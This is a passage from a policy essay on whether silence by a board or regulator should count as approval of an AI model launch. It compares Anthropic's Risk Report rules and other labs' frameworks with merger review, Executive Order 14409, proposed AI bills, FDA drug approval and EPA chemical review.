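The default changes if what Anthropic calls marginal risk analysis plays "a major role" in a decision to move forward. The board and the trust must then both give the Risk Report their "explicit approval". Marginal risk analysis is the argument that a model adds relatively little danger because other companies' models already pose similar risks. For example, a company might accept that its model could help people carry out cyberattacks, but argue that attackers can already get nearly the same help elsewhere.

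The word "explicit" rules out deemed approval. If the seven directors approve the report on day 3 and the trustees have not answered by day 10, the report remains unapproved. Either body can block the report by not answering. The policy's approval procedure sets no deadline for either body, and the policy does not specify whether an unanswered request lapses or stays pending.

Another of Anthropic's rules may make a long silence work like deemed rejection. Each Risk Report describes the company's models as of a certain date, which can be at most 30 days before publication. If the two bodies receive the report 10 days after that date and have to approve it before publication, as the order of the steps suggests, they have 20 days left. After that, Anthropic would have to choose a later date and update the report, and the policy does not settle whether an approval already given by one body would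 carry over. If the silence went on for months, Anthropic could also miss its six-month limit for publishing the next report.

Outside review could take longer than that. Anthropic requires it when a report covers models capable enough to automate AI research and the public version omits important information. The reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. In the example, they could receive it as late as day 17 and comment as late as day 47. If directors waited for comments that late, Anthropic would miss the day 30 deadline for publishing the report. Anthropic intends to work towards finishing such reviews before the board and the trust consider a report, and may later require this.

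Besides approving a report or staying silent, the trust can request an outside review. It has had this power since April 2026 and must also approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic's published history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026). If the trustees request a review but never approve a reviewer, the review cannot begin. On the ordinary route, requesting a review does not suspend a launch, so trustees with doubts can get a second opinion but not necessarily more time.

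### Who picks the route, and what the approval covers

The two routes have opposite defaults, so it matters who decides which one applies. The approval rule in Anthropic's policy does not name who decides, but elsewhere the policy makes the Responsible Scaling Officer responsible for judgment calls on how to interpret it. The officer would therefore probably decide whether marginal risk plays a major role. On the ordinary route, the officer also shares the final decision with the chief executive. A narrow reading of "major" would turn a required approval into a notification. The directors and trustees would still receive the report and could complain that it leaned on competitors' risks more than the executives admitted, but the model might already have launched by then.

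A second difficulty is that the two bodies approve Risk Reports rather than launches, and Anthropic doesn't publish a Risk Report with every model. A model released in March might first appear in a report in May, after it had been public for two months. If that report depended on marginal risk and the board never approved it, the approval rule would not require Anthropic to withdraw the model.

Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model that is significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed, but the approval rule mentions only Risk Reports. Read literally, the rule would let the executives launch a much stronger model between two reports without a vote by either body, on the ground that competitors' models were just as dangerous. Anthropic may well ask for a vote in practice, and its policy leaves it free to be more careful than the text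 requires.

Earlier versions of the policy had a default that did not depend on directors. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the first version committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The board's silence would not have lifted that pause. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing that if one company stopped while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. When Anthropic now wants to proceed partly because its competitors are taking similar risks, the main procedural obstacle is the need for two explicit approvals.

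Anthropic has also missed a deadline that had no default attached. In October 2024, it disclosed that it had completed a round of model tests three days after the three-month limit in its policy. It said the extra time had improved the tests, and its new policy extended the limit to six months. That was a sensible response to a small delay. But if directors faced no consequence for missing a deadline, a company could similarly apologise for their late answer and then allow more time.

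### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind (2025) describes its risk assessments as including "explicit determinations of risk acceptability". As with Anthropic's explicit approval, nobody can make such a determination by staying silent. But this protects the board's role only if the board must make the determination. If managers make it, they can do so explicitly without the directors knowing about the launch. The company added further capability levels to its framework in April 2026.

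In frameworks published in early 2025, Microsoft gave the final say on deployment to executive officers or their delegates, and Meta gave it to a leadership team. xAI's 2025 framework provided for "risk owners", each responsible for a particular kind of danger, but that role is not the same as a vote on a launch. Where executives have the final say, the launch goes ahead despite the board's silence, as on Anthropic's ordinary route, unless another rule reserves the decision to the directors.

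## Waiting periods in merger review and in government testing of AI models

Merger law includes a deadline for reviewers and a written rule for what happens if they do not respond, both of which the AI companies' rules mostly lack. In the United States and the European Union, companies that plan a large merger must notify the authorities and wait. If the authorities have not acted by the deadline, the merger can go ahead. An executive order of June 2026 provides for a voluntary period in which the US government can examine advanced AI models before their release, but its rules are much vaguer than those for mergers.

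### Thirty days, unless the agency asks for more

The American procedure comes from the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 and is carried out by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Antitrust Division of the Department of Justice (DOJ). Before the act, companies often completed a merger before either agency had properly examined it. According to the FTC and DOJ's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025*, consumers suffered harm in the meantime, and courts often would not break up the merged company even if an agency could prove that the merger was illegal. Congress wanted the agencies to examine mergers while they could still stop them.

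The buyer and the seller usually both file a form with information about the deal, the industry and their own businesses. They may not close the deal for 30 days after the filing is complete, or 15 days for a bankruptcy sale or a cash tender offer, in which the buyer offers shareholders cash for their shares. If the agencies do nothing in that time, the companies may close the deal.

An agency that wants a closer look can send a "second request" for information and documents before the waiting period ends. The companies must then wait until 30 days after both have substantially complied (for a cash tender offer or bankruptcy sale, ten days after the buyer has complied). If the request arrives on day 28 and the companies need 120 days to collect the documents, the wait ends around day 178, and most of that time depends on how fast the companies work.

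If the agency takes no action in the extra 30 days, the companies may close. If it objects, it normally has to persuade a judge to stop them. In August 2025, the FTC challenged Edwards Lifesciences' purchase of JenaValve, a rival maker of heart devices. A federal court later issued an injunction, and the companies abandoned the deal. The FTC also sued that year to block GTCR's purchase of Surmodics, which makes coatings for medical devices, but the court ruled against the agency. The agencies' power is therefore close to a veto right with a waiting period, except that a court decides whether the veto stands.

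The companies can also give an agency more time. If questions remain near day 30, the buyer can withdraw the filing and resubmit it within two business days without paying a new fee, but only once. This starts another 30 days and may spare both companies a second request, which is expensive to answer. In longer investigations, companies often sign a timing agreement, promising not to close the deal for a further period, commonly 60 to 90 days, after they have complied with the second request. This gives them a chance to persuade the agency not to sue.

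Companies can also ask the agencies to end the waiting period early. In fiscal year 2016, the agencies granted 1,102 of 1,374 such requests. In 2023 they granted none of 780, and in 2025 they granted 265 of 911. While the agencies were refusing nearly all requests, the only sign that a harmless merger could close was generally that 30 days had passed without word from them.

Under section 7A of the Clayton Act, the law that Hart-Scott-Rodino amended, an agency that fails to act on a merger can still challenge it later. In December 2020, the FTC sued Facebook, now Meta, over its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, which the agency had let go ahead in 2012 and 2014. After so many years the FTC had a hard case to make, and a federal judge ruled for Meta in November 2025.

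The companies must also complete the merger within a year of the end of the waiting period or file again. This deadline works like an expiry date on an approval, and it keeps them from merging based on a filing that describes the market as it was several years earlier.

### How often the agencies stay silent

In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, companies reported 2,006 transactions. The agencies opened at least an initial investigation in 189. They could send a second request in 1,944 of the 2,006 and did so in 41, or 2.1%. In the rest, they let the first waiting period end without demanding more.

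The agencies sent second requests in four of the 19 transactions worth over $10 billion (about 21%), but in only 21 of the 1,326 worth less than $1 billion (about 1.6%). This difference makes it harder to apply the merger rules to AI companies. Letting reviewers approve most requests by doing nothing saves a lot of work when nearly all requests are harmless. But a board that receives perhaps a dozen launch requests a year, each for one of the most capable models in the world, is more like an agency that sees only the 19 largest mergers, and it would save little work by staying silent.

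Reported transactions more than doubled from 1,637 in fiscal year 2020 to 3,520 in 2021, but second requests rose only from 48 to 66. Their share of transactions fell from 3.0% to 1.9%, then to 1.6% in 2022. The agencies may not have had enough people to investigate more mergers, or the additional mergers may have been less worrying than usual. The counts don't show which explanation is right. Either way, the agencies' heavier workload did not make companies wait longer.

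Outsiders often cannot tell why an agency let a merger through, even after a long investigation. The agency may have been satisfied or doubted that it could win in court. Akin Gump's *Agency Time Report* (2026), a law firm's review of merger investigations, found that the agencies issued formal statements on only a fraction of the known second-request investigations that closed in 2025.

### Deemed approval in the European Union

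The European Commission, which reviews the largest mergers in the EU, works under a stricter rule. If it misses its deadline, the merger counts as compatible with the common market under Article 10(6) of the EU Merger Regulation. This is deemed approval in the full sense because it gives the company legal clearance, while the end of an American waiting period means only that the agencies did not stop the merger in time.

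The Commission has 25 working days for its initial review, or 35 if the companies offer remedies or a member state asks to take over the case. If it has serious doubts, it opens an in-depth investigation, which can last up to 90 working days. This limit rises to 105 if the companies offer remedies late in the process, and the companies can request or agree to up to 20 more. An in-depth investigation can therefore take at most 125 working days, about six months, unless the deadline is suspended.

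The review period starts on the working day after the Commission receives a complete notification. It pauses if the companies fail to provide information and the Commission has to demand it by formal decision, and it resumes when they comply. Companies tend to spend weeks or months discussing a draft with officials before they file, so the Commission has often done much of its work before the period starts.

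With these tools, the Commission rarely needs to let a deadline pass. If officials still have serious doubts on day 24, they can open the longer investigation without proving that the merger is harmful. Deemed approvals under Article 10(6) are therefore very rare. The rule mainly protects companies from waiting indefinitely, and it gives officials a strong reason to decide on time.

When the Commission misses a deadline and a merger is deemed approved, it is unclear whether the Commission could later revoke the approval because the companies had supplied incorrect information. The regulation allows it to revoke a decision it has taken on the basis of such information, but with deemed approval it has taken no decision.

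The European Commission can fine a company for giving it misleading information during a merger review, whether or not it revokes its approval. In 2017 it fined Facebook €110 million for doing so during the 2014 WhatsApp review. Facebook kept WhatsApp because the Commission had not relied on that information alone when it cleared the merger.

### What a part-time board has instead

Silence is tolerable in merger review largely because professional staff at the agencies look through the filings and pick out those that need more work. The directors of the seven-director company have no such staff, and neither, as far as outsiders can tell, does OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. A merger agency that is silent for 30 days has probably decided that the deal is not worth investigating further, but if the seven directors are silent for ten days, they may have read the file and found nothing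 wrong, or nobody may have opened it.

A board could easily copy the second request. Suppose that on day 9 one director asks for a missing test of the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Management delivers it on day 14, and a new ten-day period ends on day 24. This works only if one director can make the request alone, because a board without a quorum could not vote for an extension when it needed one. A single director could abuse this power by making one request after another. American law prevents this kind of abuse by limiting the agency to one second request, after which only a court can extend the wait.

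Merger authorities can also punish companies that withhold or alter information. In the US, a company that breaks the filing or waiting rules can owe up to $53,088 a day. Amedisys, a home health company, agreed to pay $1.1 million after the DOJ accused it of falsely certifying that it had handed over all requested documents. The DOJ has also sued the investment firm KKR for allegedly altering and withholding documents in its filings. The maximum penalty in that case is over $650 million, and the case was still pending when the FTC and DOJ published their report.

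Directors cannot fine their chief executive for leaving out a bad test result. They can dismiss the chief executive, but they must first find out about the omission, and they may hesitate to take such a drastic step over just one.

When a deadline starts to run also depends on what counts as a complete file. In February 2025, the US agencies introduced a longer merger form because they considered the old one, then nearly 50 years old, insufficient for modern mergers. A federal court in Texas struck down the new form a year later. While the appeal continues, companies can start the waiting period with the old form, even though the agencies believe it leaves out information they need. Directors would have the same problem if management decided what belonged in the safety file. The ten days would start even if the file was incomplete, and the directors might spend half of them working out what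 was missing.

An AI company may be able to reverse a launch more easily than a merger authority can undo a merger. Separating two companies that have combined their staff and factories is slow and sometimes impossible. A company that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off within hours, as Anthropic did in June 2026 when the government restricted two of its models.

This makes a mistaken approval easier to correct, as long as the company has not released the weights and somebody can order the shutdown even if the board lacks a quorum. But the harm may also happen faster. A bad merger typically raises prices over months or years, while an attacker with access to a dangerous model might be able to cause harm within a weekend.

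### Up to 30 days under Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models", models whose ability to carry out cyberattacks passes a classified threshold. Under the framework, developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners" (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026).

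Under Hart-Scott-Rodino, merging companies must wait at least 30 days unless the agency lets them close early. The order's framework instead provides for at most 30 days, so a developer who gives the government five days has stayed within it. An earlier draft reportedly set the period at 90 days, according to TechTarget.

The period also ends before the release to trusted partners, not the public release. Hecht, Barron and Teo (2026), in *AI*, describe it as access before "broader release", which could easily be misread as meaning the public release. If a developer gives a model to the government on 1 September, to selected partners on 1 October and to everyone else on 1 November, the government has two months with the model before the public can use it, but the order provides for only the first month.

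The order does not specify what happens if the government does not respond within the 30 days. Nothing in the order requires the developer to wait, and it rules out reading this part as authority for mandatory licensing or "preclearance" of new models. The government's silence therefore cannot block a launch under the order, but the developer could not later claim that silence as approval of the release.

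Developers may also not know whether the framework applies to their model, because the threshold is classified. They can ask the government, but the order sets no deadline for an answer.

The framework may have filled some of these gaps, for example by setting a deadline for the government or a rule for what happens if it does not respond. The public cannot check, because the administration reportedly completed the framework in early August 2026 but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

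### The twelve days before GPT-5.6 became widely available

Two events in June 2026, before the framework was ready, suggest that developers may have to wait for an answer whatever the order provides. On 12 June, the Department of Commerce used its powers over exports to make Anthropic suspend foreign nationals' access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to a letter from five senators, which Senator Gillibrand's office (2026) released in August, Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for all users worldwide. It restored Mythos 5 to a group of trusted partners on 26 June, and the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June.

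The models were under a hold for those 18 days, but it began after their release. If the Department of Commerce had stopped answering Anthropic's messages on 20 June, the restrictions would have stayed in force.

OpenAI was meanwhile preparing to launch GPT-5.6. It showed the government the model and its launch plans, and the government asked for a slower start. OpenAI therefore released the model only to a small group of partners on 26 June and told the government who they were. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned to open the model to everyone that day. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

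The Center for American Progress argues that this is effectively licensing. It says the action against Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer, so OpenAI's agreement two weeks later was not really voluntary. The think tank is a firm critic of the administration, and it infers OpenAI's motive from the timing. OpenAI may have had its own reasons to start with a limited launch, as it did again with GPT-6 Astra in September. But Altman's message shows that the company would have preferred to launch the model fully in June.

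Nobody knows what OpenAI would have done if the government had never replied. Its announcement promised a broader release later without making it conditional on permission, and no rule in the order prevented this. But OpenAI had very recently seen what the government could do to a company's models. The request therefore seems to have worked as a hold, even though OpenAI was formally free to launch without a reply. Unlike merging companies, which know the date on which they may close their deal, OpenAI had no set date for the wait to end.

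A company's written default for board silence could fail in a similar way. Even if the rules allow a launch after ten days without a response, a cautious chief executive may wait for explicit approval because the directors can dismiss them. That decision would depend largely on how the directors reacted the last time someone launched a model without hearing from them.

In their letter, the five senators asked the administration for the standards, decision timelines and appeal process that it applies to AI models, and gave it 30 days to reply. Missing a deadline set in a letter from senators has no automatic consequence.

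### Proposals for a law

Several proposals would replace these informal arrangements with a statute. OpenAI's proposal has the clearest rule on what happens if the government misses its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, describes the proposal as a mandatory pre-release test by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. CAISI could not block a release, and if it had not finished testing by the deadline, the developer could launch the model anyway.

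The Institute for Security and Technology objects that such a requirement would work only as well as CAISI can keep up with every new model. The merger figures for 2021 give this objection some support, since the share of filings that drew second requests fell when the number of filings doubled. OpenAI's proposal also gives the government less power than merger review does. An agency that finds a problem with a merger in time can ask a court to stop it, but CAISI would have no power over a launch even if it finished its tests early and found something alarming.

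Senate negotiators were discussing a stronger power in September 2026 but had not published a text. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the government would be able to block certain models it judged unsafe, and that the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. The report suggests that the government would have to act to stop a launch, in which case a developer could release its model if the government did nothing. A developer whose model was blocked would have to go to court, whereas under American merger rules the government has to go to court to block a merger.

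By December, members of Congress had put forward three more detailed bills, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares. All three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but they differ in what a developer needs before launching a model. The comparison mentions no rule on silence in any of the bills, so the last column of the table is inferred from the powers it describes.

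| Bill | What the developer faces before release | If the government is silent |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Evaluation by independent organisations, with no binding federal safety standards | The launch probably goes ahead |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Tests by government evaluators inside the company, and binding safety standards | Unclear, as it depends on whether the launch must wait for the tests |
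| MONITOR Act | Evaluation by independent organisations, and government approval | The launch waits, unless the bill sets a deadline after which silence counts as approval |

The SAFE AI Act would cover models that a company uses only internally, because evaluators would test models before internal deployment as well. Merger rules have no close equivalent. If such a model had to wait for its tests, the company's own staff could not use it until the government responded, whereas a block on public release alone would not affect them. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately after the bill became law, but most of the bill's other measures would start only 18 months later.

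Senator Adam Schiff, one of the five who had written to the administration in August, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing regime that would in effect formalise what the administration was already doing. Under a licensing law, launching a model without approval would be illegal, whereas in June OpenAI could have launched GPT-5.6 without an answer and accepted the risk.

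Under a licensing regime, a developer must wait whenever the regulator is late, so how the bill handles deadlines matters more than if it only let the government object. If the bill allowed a launch after, for example, 60 days without a decision, it would work much like OpenAI's proposal whenever the regulator was overloaded, although a regulator that decided in time could still refuse.

American administrative law gives developers some protection against delay even if a licensing statute sets no deadline. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a court can order a federal agency to take action it has unreasonably delayed, so a developer could sue a regulator that never answered. But the court would normally order the regulator to make a decision, not to approve the model, and the developer could not release the model during the case.

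## Where a regulator's silence counted as approval, and what followed

The United States used to let new drugs and new chemicals onto the market if the regulator stayed silent. It ended this rule for drugs in 1962 and for chemicals in 2016, and the regulator now has to make a decision before anyone can sell the product. The two reforms give some idea of what can go wrong under deemed approval and what a regulator needs to manage without it, though neither is a clean test because Congress changed other rules at the same time.

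### Thalidomide and the sixty-day limit

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required companies to apply to the government before selling a new drug. If the government did nothing, the application took effect on the sixtieth day after filing and the company could sell the drug. The government could postpone that date to as late as the 180th day by writing to the company. To refuse an application, it had to offer the company a hearing and issue an order before the application took effect. It could refuse simply because it had too little information to tell whether the drug was safe, so a company whose application was questioned had to show that its drug was safe.

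Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist, joined the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in August 1960, when only about a dozen doctors reviewed applications there, some half-time. She explains in her recollections, published by the FDA, that her supervisors gave her the thalidomide application that September because a sleeping pill seemed an easy start for a newcomer. Thalidomide was already on sale in Europe, and doctors often prescribed it for morning sickness too, according to WTOP's *She stood between a dangerous drug and a generation of American babies* (2024). The American company Merrell hoped to start selling it by Christmas.

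Kelsey and two other reviewers, a chemist and a fellow pharmacologist, each found gaps in the application. The evidence from patients was about thirty doctors' reports, most of them closer to testimonials than to scientific studies. On 10 November, as the 60 days were running out, Kelsey wrote to Merrell that the application was incomplete. The letter neither approved nor refused the application, as Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* recounts, and it gave the FDA another 60 days. Merrell sent more material, the reviewers found that lacking too, and the 60-day period restarted several times.

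During the extra time, evidence emerged that was not in the file. Early in 1961, Kelsey read a letter in the British Medical Journal about patients who developed painful nerve damage after taking thalidomide for a long time. She asked Merrell about the nerve damage and then about pregnancy, because she thought a drug that harmed adults within a few months might also harm a fetus. Merrell had no adequate study of the risk to a fetus. On 30 November 1961, it told the FDA that the German manufacturer was withdrawing the drug, which doctors in Germany had tentatively linked to birth defects. Merrell withdrew its application the following March.

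More than a year passed between Kelsey's first letter and the news from Germany. If the FDA had only postponed the application, its time to act would have run out in early March 1961, almost nine months before that news. It would then have had to refuse the drug formally and defend the refusal without knowing about the birth defects. It might well have won, because lack of information was a valid ground for refusal, but Kelsey's letters made a formal dispute unnecessary.

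The FDA also worked hard to avoid approving drugs by accident. Kelsey recalled that reviewers got a reminder on the 59th day of every application, because the agency feared that someone might be "asleep at the switch". She had heard of one drug being approved by accident this way. One known accident is a good record, but it took full-time officials and a reminder system to achieve. The seven directors have other jobs and may have no one to remind them on day 9.

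An informal code at the FDA discouraged reviewers from restarting the clock with one objection at a time. Kelsey wrote that it "was not sporting" to save up an objection until the 60 days had passed. Reviewers had to describe the gaps specifically, and the chemist, the pharmacologist and the doctor were supposed to combine their objections. If a company lets any director restart the ten days by asking for a missing test, it could likewise require the directors to combine their questions in a single list.

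### The 1962 rule for new drugs

Congress tightened American drug law in response to the deaths and birth defects that thalidomide caused in Europe, according to the Congressional Research Service's *How FDA Approves Drugs and Regulates Their Safety and Effectiveness* (2013). Under the Drug Amendments of 1962, a company may sell a new drug only if the government has approved its application. The FDA has 180 days, or a longer period agreed with the company, to approve the application or offer the company a hearing on whether to approve it.

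The amendments contain no rule for what happens if the FDA neither approves an application nor offers the company a hearing. By default, the drug stays off the market and the application stays pending. Congress set a timetable for the hearing, but it starts only when the FDA offers one, so it doesn't help a company that has heard nothing. After the offer, the company has 30 days to request the hearing, which must normally start within 90 days after that. The final order is due within 90 days of the date set for the last written arguments.

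The amendments also made it easier to stop the sale of a dangerous drug. Under the 1938 act, the government had to give the company notice and an opportunity for a hearing before suspending a drug. Kelsey called withdrawal "quite a tedious procedure", so she wanted every problem solved before approval. Since 1962, the cabinet secretary responsible for the FDA has been able to suspend approval of a drug immediately if it poses an imminent hazard to public health, and the company gets its hearing afterwards. If the secretary is absent, the acting secretary can do this, but neither can delegate the power.

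A company's board could copy this arrangement by passing a resolution that lets one named director, or a named stand-in, take a model offline at once to stop harm, with the full board reviewing the decision later. The board would still need a quorum to approve a launch.

The effect of changing the default is hard to isolate, because in the same amendments Congress began to require proof that a drug works, in addition to proof that it is safe. If approvals slowed or drugs became safer after 1962, either change could be responsible.

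### Why a clinical trial can start after 30 days

Congress left a different default in place for experiments. Under the U.S. Code's *New drugs*, a company cannot sell a drug without an approval in effect. To test the drug on people, it sends the FDA its plans and laboratory results, and can begin after 30 days unless the FDA puts the trial on hold. This seems backwards at first, because people know less about a drug before its first trial than when the company applies to sell it.

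The main reason for the difference is that fewer people are in danger if the FDA overlooks a problem with a trial. A trial may involve a few dozen volunteers under medical supervision, and the doctors can stop it at the first sign of harm. If every trial had to wait for written approval, a slow reviewer would delay each stage of testing and the evidence the FDA needs for its later decision about sales.

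This reasoning depends on the trials being real, and in 1960 many were not. The 1938 act told the government to exempt drugs that qualified experts were merely investigating. Americans were already taking thalidomide while Kelsey was keeping it out of the shops. Merrell gave the FDA a list of thirty or forty investigators who had the drug. The FDA learned only after Merrell had withdrawn it that about a thousand other doctors had received it during a publicity drive. Some of the doctors had heard that the drug was about to go on sale and that they didn't need to keep careful records.

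The 1962 amendments let the government set conditions that distinguish a drug trial from a sale. It may require a company to report its animal tests first and keep records of the results, and require each investigator to sign an agreement to supervise the patients and not pass the drug on to others. Investigators must also tell patients the drug is experimental and get their consent, although the 1962 text let doctors skip this if they considered it unfeasible or against the patient's interests.

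An AI company that gives a model to a small group of organisations before its public launch does something similar. Silence would be a more tolerable basis for this if the company knew who had the model, logged their use of it and could cut off their access. It would be a poor basis for releasing the weights, because nobody can recall them. A "limited" release to thousands of customers would have the same weakness as Merrell's trials.

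### New chemicals before and after 2016

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 required companies to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before making or importing a new chemical. They could start after 90 days if the agency raised no objection, as *What the New TSCA Has Accomplished* explains. Companies did not have to produce new safety data for the notice, so EPA staff often had to estimate a chemical's dangers from what they knew about similar ones.

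Most chemicals reached the market without a finding about their risks. According to the EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA*, the agency made such findings for about 20% of submissions and "dropped" the other 80% from further review. Dropping a chemical was often a kind of decision, since staff ended their review after a first look, much as the merger agencies do. But the EPA did not have to record or publish its reasons, so outsiders could not tell whether staff had judged a chemical harmless or had run out of time.

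By September 2004, companies had submitted more than 32,000 notices. EPA's *Summary of Accomplishments* reports that about 10% had led to restrictions, further tests or a withdrawal in the face of regulation. Nobody knows how many of the remaining chemicals EPA should have objected to. This makes the old rule difficult to judge fairly, because its delays were short and easy to measure, but few records exist that would reveal its mistakes.

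The Lautenberg Act changed the default on 22 June 2016. The EPA now has to decide whether each new chemical presents an unreasonable risk, and the company must wait for the answer. The new rule applied as soon as the president signed it, when several hundred chemicals were partway through review (EPA, 2016). The agency restarted 334 reviews, and the queue grew to about 600 by January 2017, according to *EPA Confirms It Will Regulate Most New Chemicals*. The EPA later announced that it had cut the backlog to about 150, partly by reviewing similar chemicals together, but the backlog grew again.

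| | Before the reform | After the reform |
|---|---|---|
| The EPA is silent for 90 days | The company may make the chemical | The company must wait |
| Chemicals that need a finding about risk | The EPA made one for about 20% | All |
| Standard notices in a year | 568 to 659 (2010 to 2015) | 167 (2024) |
| Notices that ended in restrictions, required tests or withdrawal | About 10% (up to 2004) | About 66% (up to April 2025) |
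| Cases under review | 334 (June 2016) | 427 (April 2025) |

The yearly counts before the reform come from EPA's *New Chemical Program Statistics Prior to June 22, 2016*. The two percentages are only roughly comparable, because the later one includes withdrawals for any reason. The large gap still suggests that the EPA would have restricted many more chemicals under the old law if it had been required to reach a finding on each one, although the new law also changed what the agency has to consider.

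The EPA's strictness still varied under the new default. The agency cleared about 16% of completed cases without restrictions in 2017, 66% in 2019 and 14% in 2023. The statute was the same in all three years, so the differences probably have more to do with who ran the agency and how they read the law. Requiring an AI company's board to decide on every launch would likewise guarantee a decision, but the board could still approve them all.

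Requiring a finding for every chemical raised the number of findings the EPA had to make about fivefold, but the agency complained that funding for the programme stayed flat for the first six and a half years (Chemical Processing's *Inspector General Report Exposes EPA's Resource Shortfall in TSCA Review Process*). Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that from 2017 to 2022 the EPA typically finished its reviews within 90 days less than 10% of the time (GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews*, 2023). In January 2025, the GAO added that the programme had no systematic way of managing its performance.

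In January 2026, 409 of the 446 chemicals under EPA review had been waiting for more than 90 days, and 307 of them for at least a year, according to the American Chemistry Council (2026), an industry association. Including exemption requests, the EPA had 564 cases in April 2025. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026) puts the backlog at 571 on 1 June 2026, almost unchanged after more than a year.

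The EPA is responsible for only part of this. EDF's *Industry is Scapegoating EPA for New Chemical Review Delays* (2023), from an environmental campaign group, reports that about a third of the cases with the agency were under revision, probably because companies had sent information late. In April 2025, 136 of the 427 notices were waiting for the company to supply information or sign an order. A hold ought to make companies send complete files, because they bear the delay, but evidently that incentive isn't always strong enough.

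The number of standard notices also fell, from 371 in 2018 to 178 in 2019. Long waits may have discouraged some companies, but the EPA also raised its filing fee sharply in late 2018. Requests to make a chemical in small amounts, up to 10,000 kilograms a year, held up better. In 2024, companies submitted 234 of these and 167 standard notices. The small-amount requests have a shorter review period, so some companies may have chosen to limit production rather than wait. A slow board could similarly lead management to divide a launch into pieces too small to need board approval.

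Whether a board would end up with a backlog like the EPA's depends on how it works now. If the directors already read every safety file but don't reply, a rule that requires a reply takes them only a few minutes. If they have been reading one file in five, they face the same problem as the EPA and need more staff, fewer launches or a way to sort the files. Congress is still arguing about the chemicals law. SEJ's *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk* (2026) reports that more than 30 scientists, health professionals and campaigners urged the Senate in August 2026 not to weaken it.

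### Deadlines that agencies miss

The EPA's record on chemicals is unusually bad, but federal agencies often miss deadlines. Sylvester's *Compelling Compliance* reports that between 1995 and 2014 they missed more than 1,400 of the deadlines Congress had set for them, over half of the total. Most of these deadlines were for writing regulations, so the figure is only a loose guide to how quickly officials answer applications. In one extreme case, the REAL ID Act of 2005 was supposed to stop federal agencies from accepting substandard driving licences after May 2008, but the government put off enforcement until May 2025.

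A regulator that misses its deadline can usually still refuse an application. The Supreme Court will not assume that an agency loses its power to act when the deadline passes, unless Congress has clearly provided for this. The Court reasons that the public should not suffer because officials were late.

A court can order a late agency to act, but federal courts disagree about when to do so. The Tenth Circuit issues the order automatically if the agency has missed a statutory deadline. The D.C. Circuit, which hears many of the cases against agencies, treats the missed deadline as one of several factors, including what other work the order would displace. In one case, for example, the EPA could not finish nine overdue regulations because the same court had ordered it a year earlier to complete more than 30 others.

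Congress sometimes writes a hammer provision, a rule that takes effect if an agency misses a deadline. A 1984 law on hazardous waste contained several, which would take effect on set dates unless the EPA had acted by then. Many wastes would be banned from burial, so the companies that produced them had a strong reason to help the EPA finish on time. Deemed approval removes that incentive, because a company that wants approval gains nothing by helping a slow regulator if the regulator's silence would give it the same result.

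### Drugs approved just before a deadline

The FDA has become much better at meeting deadlines since 1992, when Congress let it charge drug companies fees in return for promising to decide most applications by a target date. These deadlines put pressure on reviewers, but missing one neither approves nor rejects the application, and the drug stays off the market in the meantime.

In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn asked whether that pressure leads to worse decisions. They found that approvals bunched up shortly before the deadlines. They then compared how many safety problems emerged, once the drugs were on sale, among those the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline and those it approved at other times.

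In the results as first published, drugs that the FDA approved just before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons, and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving a boxed warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label. Few drugs are withdrawn, so the withdrawal estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 to 27.8.

The FDA disputed the data, and Carpenter and his colleagues published a correction, so the original ratios are not safe to rely on. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), which Carpenter wrote with three other colleagues, again found that approvals clustered before deadlines and that the drugs approved then had more safety withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. Evidence from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that the deadlines may have cut short discussion at the end of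 a review.

The drugs approved just before the deadline may also have been harder cases from the start, since reviewers can approve a plainly safe drug early but need more time for a doubtful one. The comparison group reduces this worry a little because it included drugs that the FDA approved after the deadline, many of which were presumably difficult too. But nobody assigned the drugs to early or late approval at random, so the studies cannot rule out this explanation.

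Among the seven directors, this evidence applies to the one who reads half the safety file on the evening of day 9 and votes yes in the morning. It supports letting a director ask for more time. It cannot show what happens when a director never replies, because FDA staff had reviewed and explicitly approved every drug in the studies. Deemed approval might be worse, since a drug or a model could be released without anyone having read the file. It might sometimes be better, if reviewers who were short of time objected to doubtful requests rather than approving them.

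Agencies under a deadline may also postpone scrutiny. Gersen found that agencies facing deadlines use interim final rules more often, and these take effect before the public has had its usual chance to comment. A board in a hurry might similarly approve a model on condition that the company runs the missing tests after launch.

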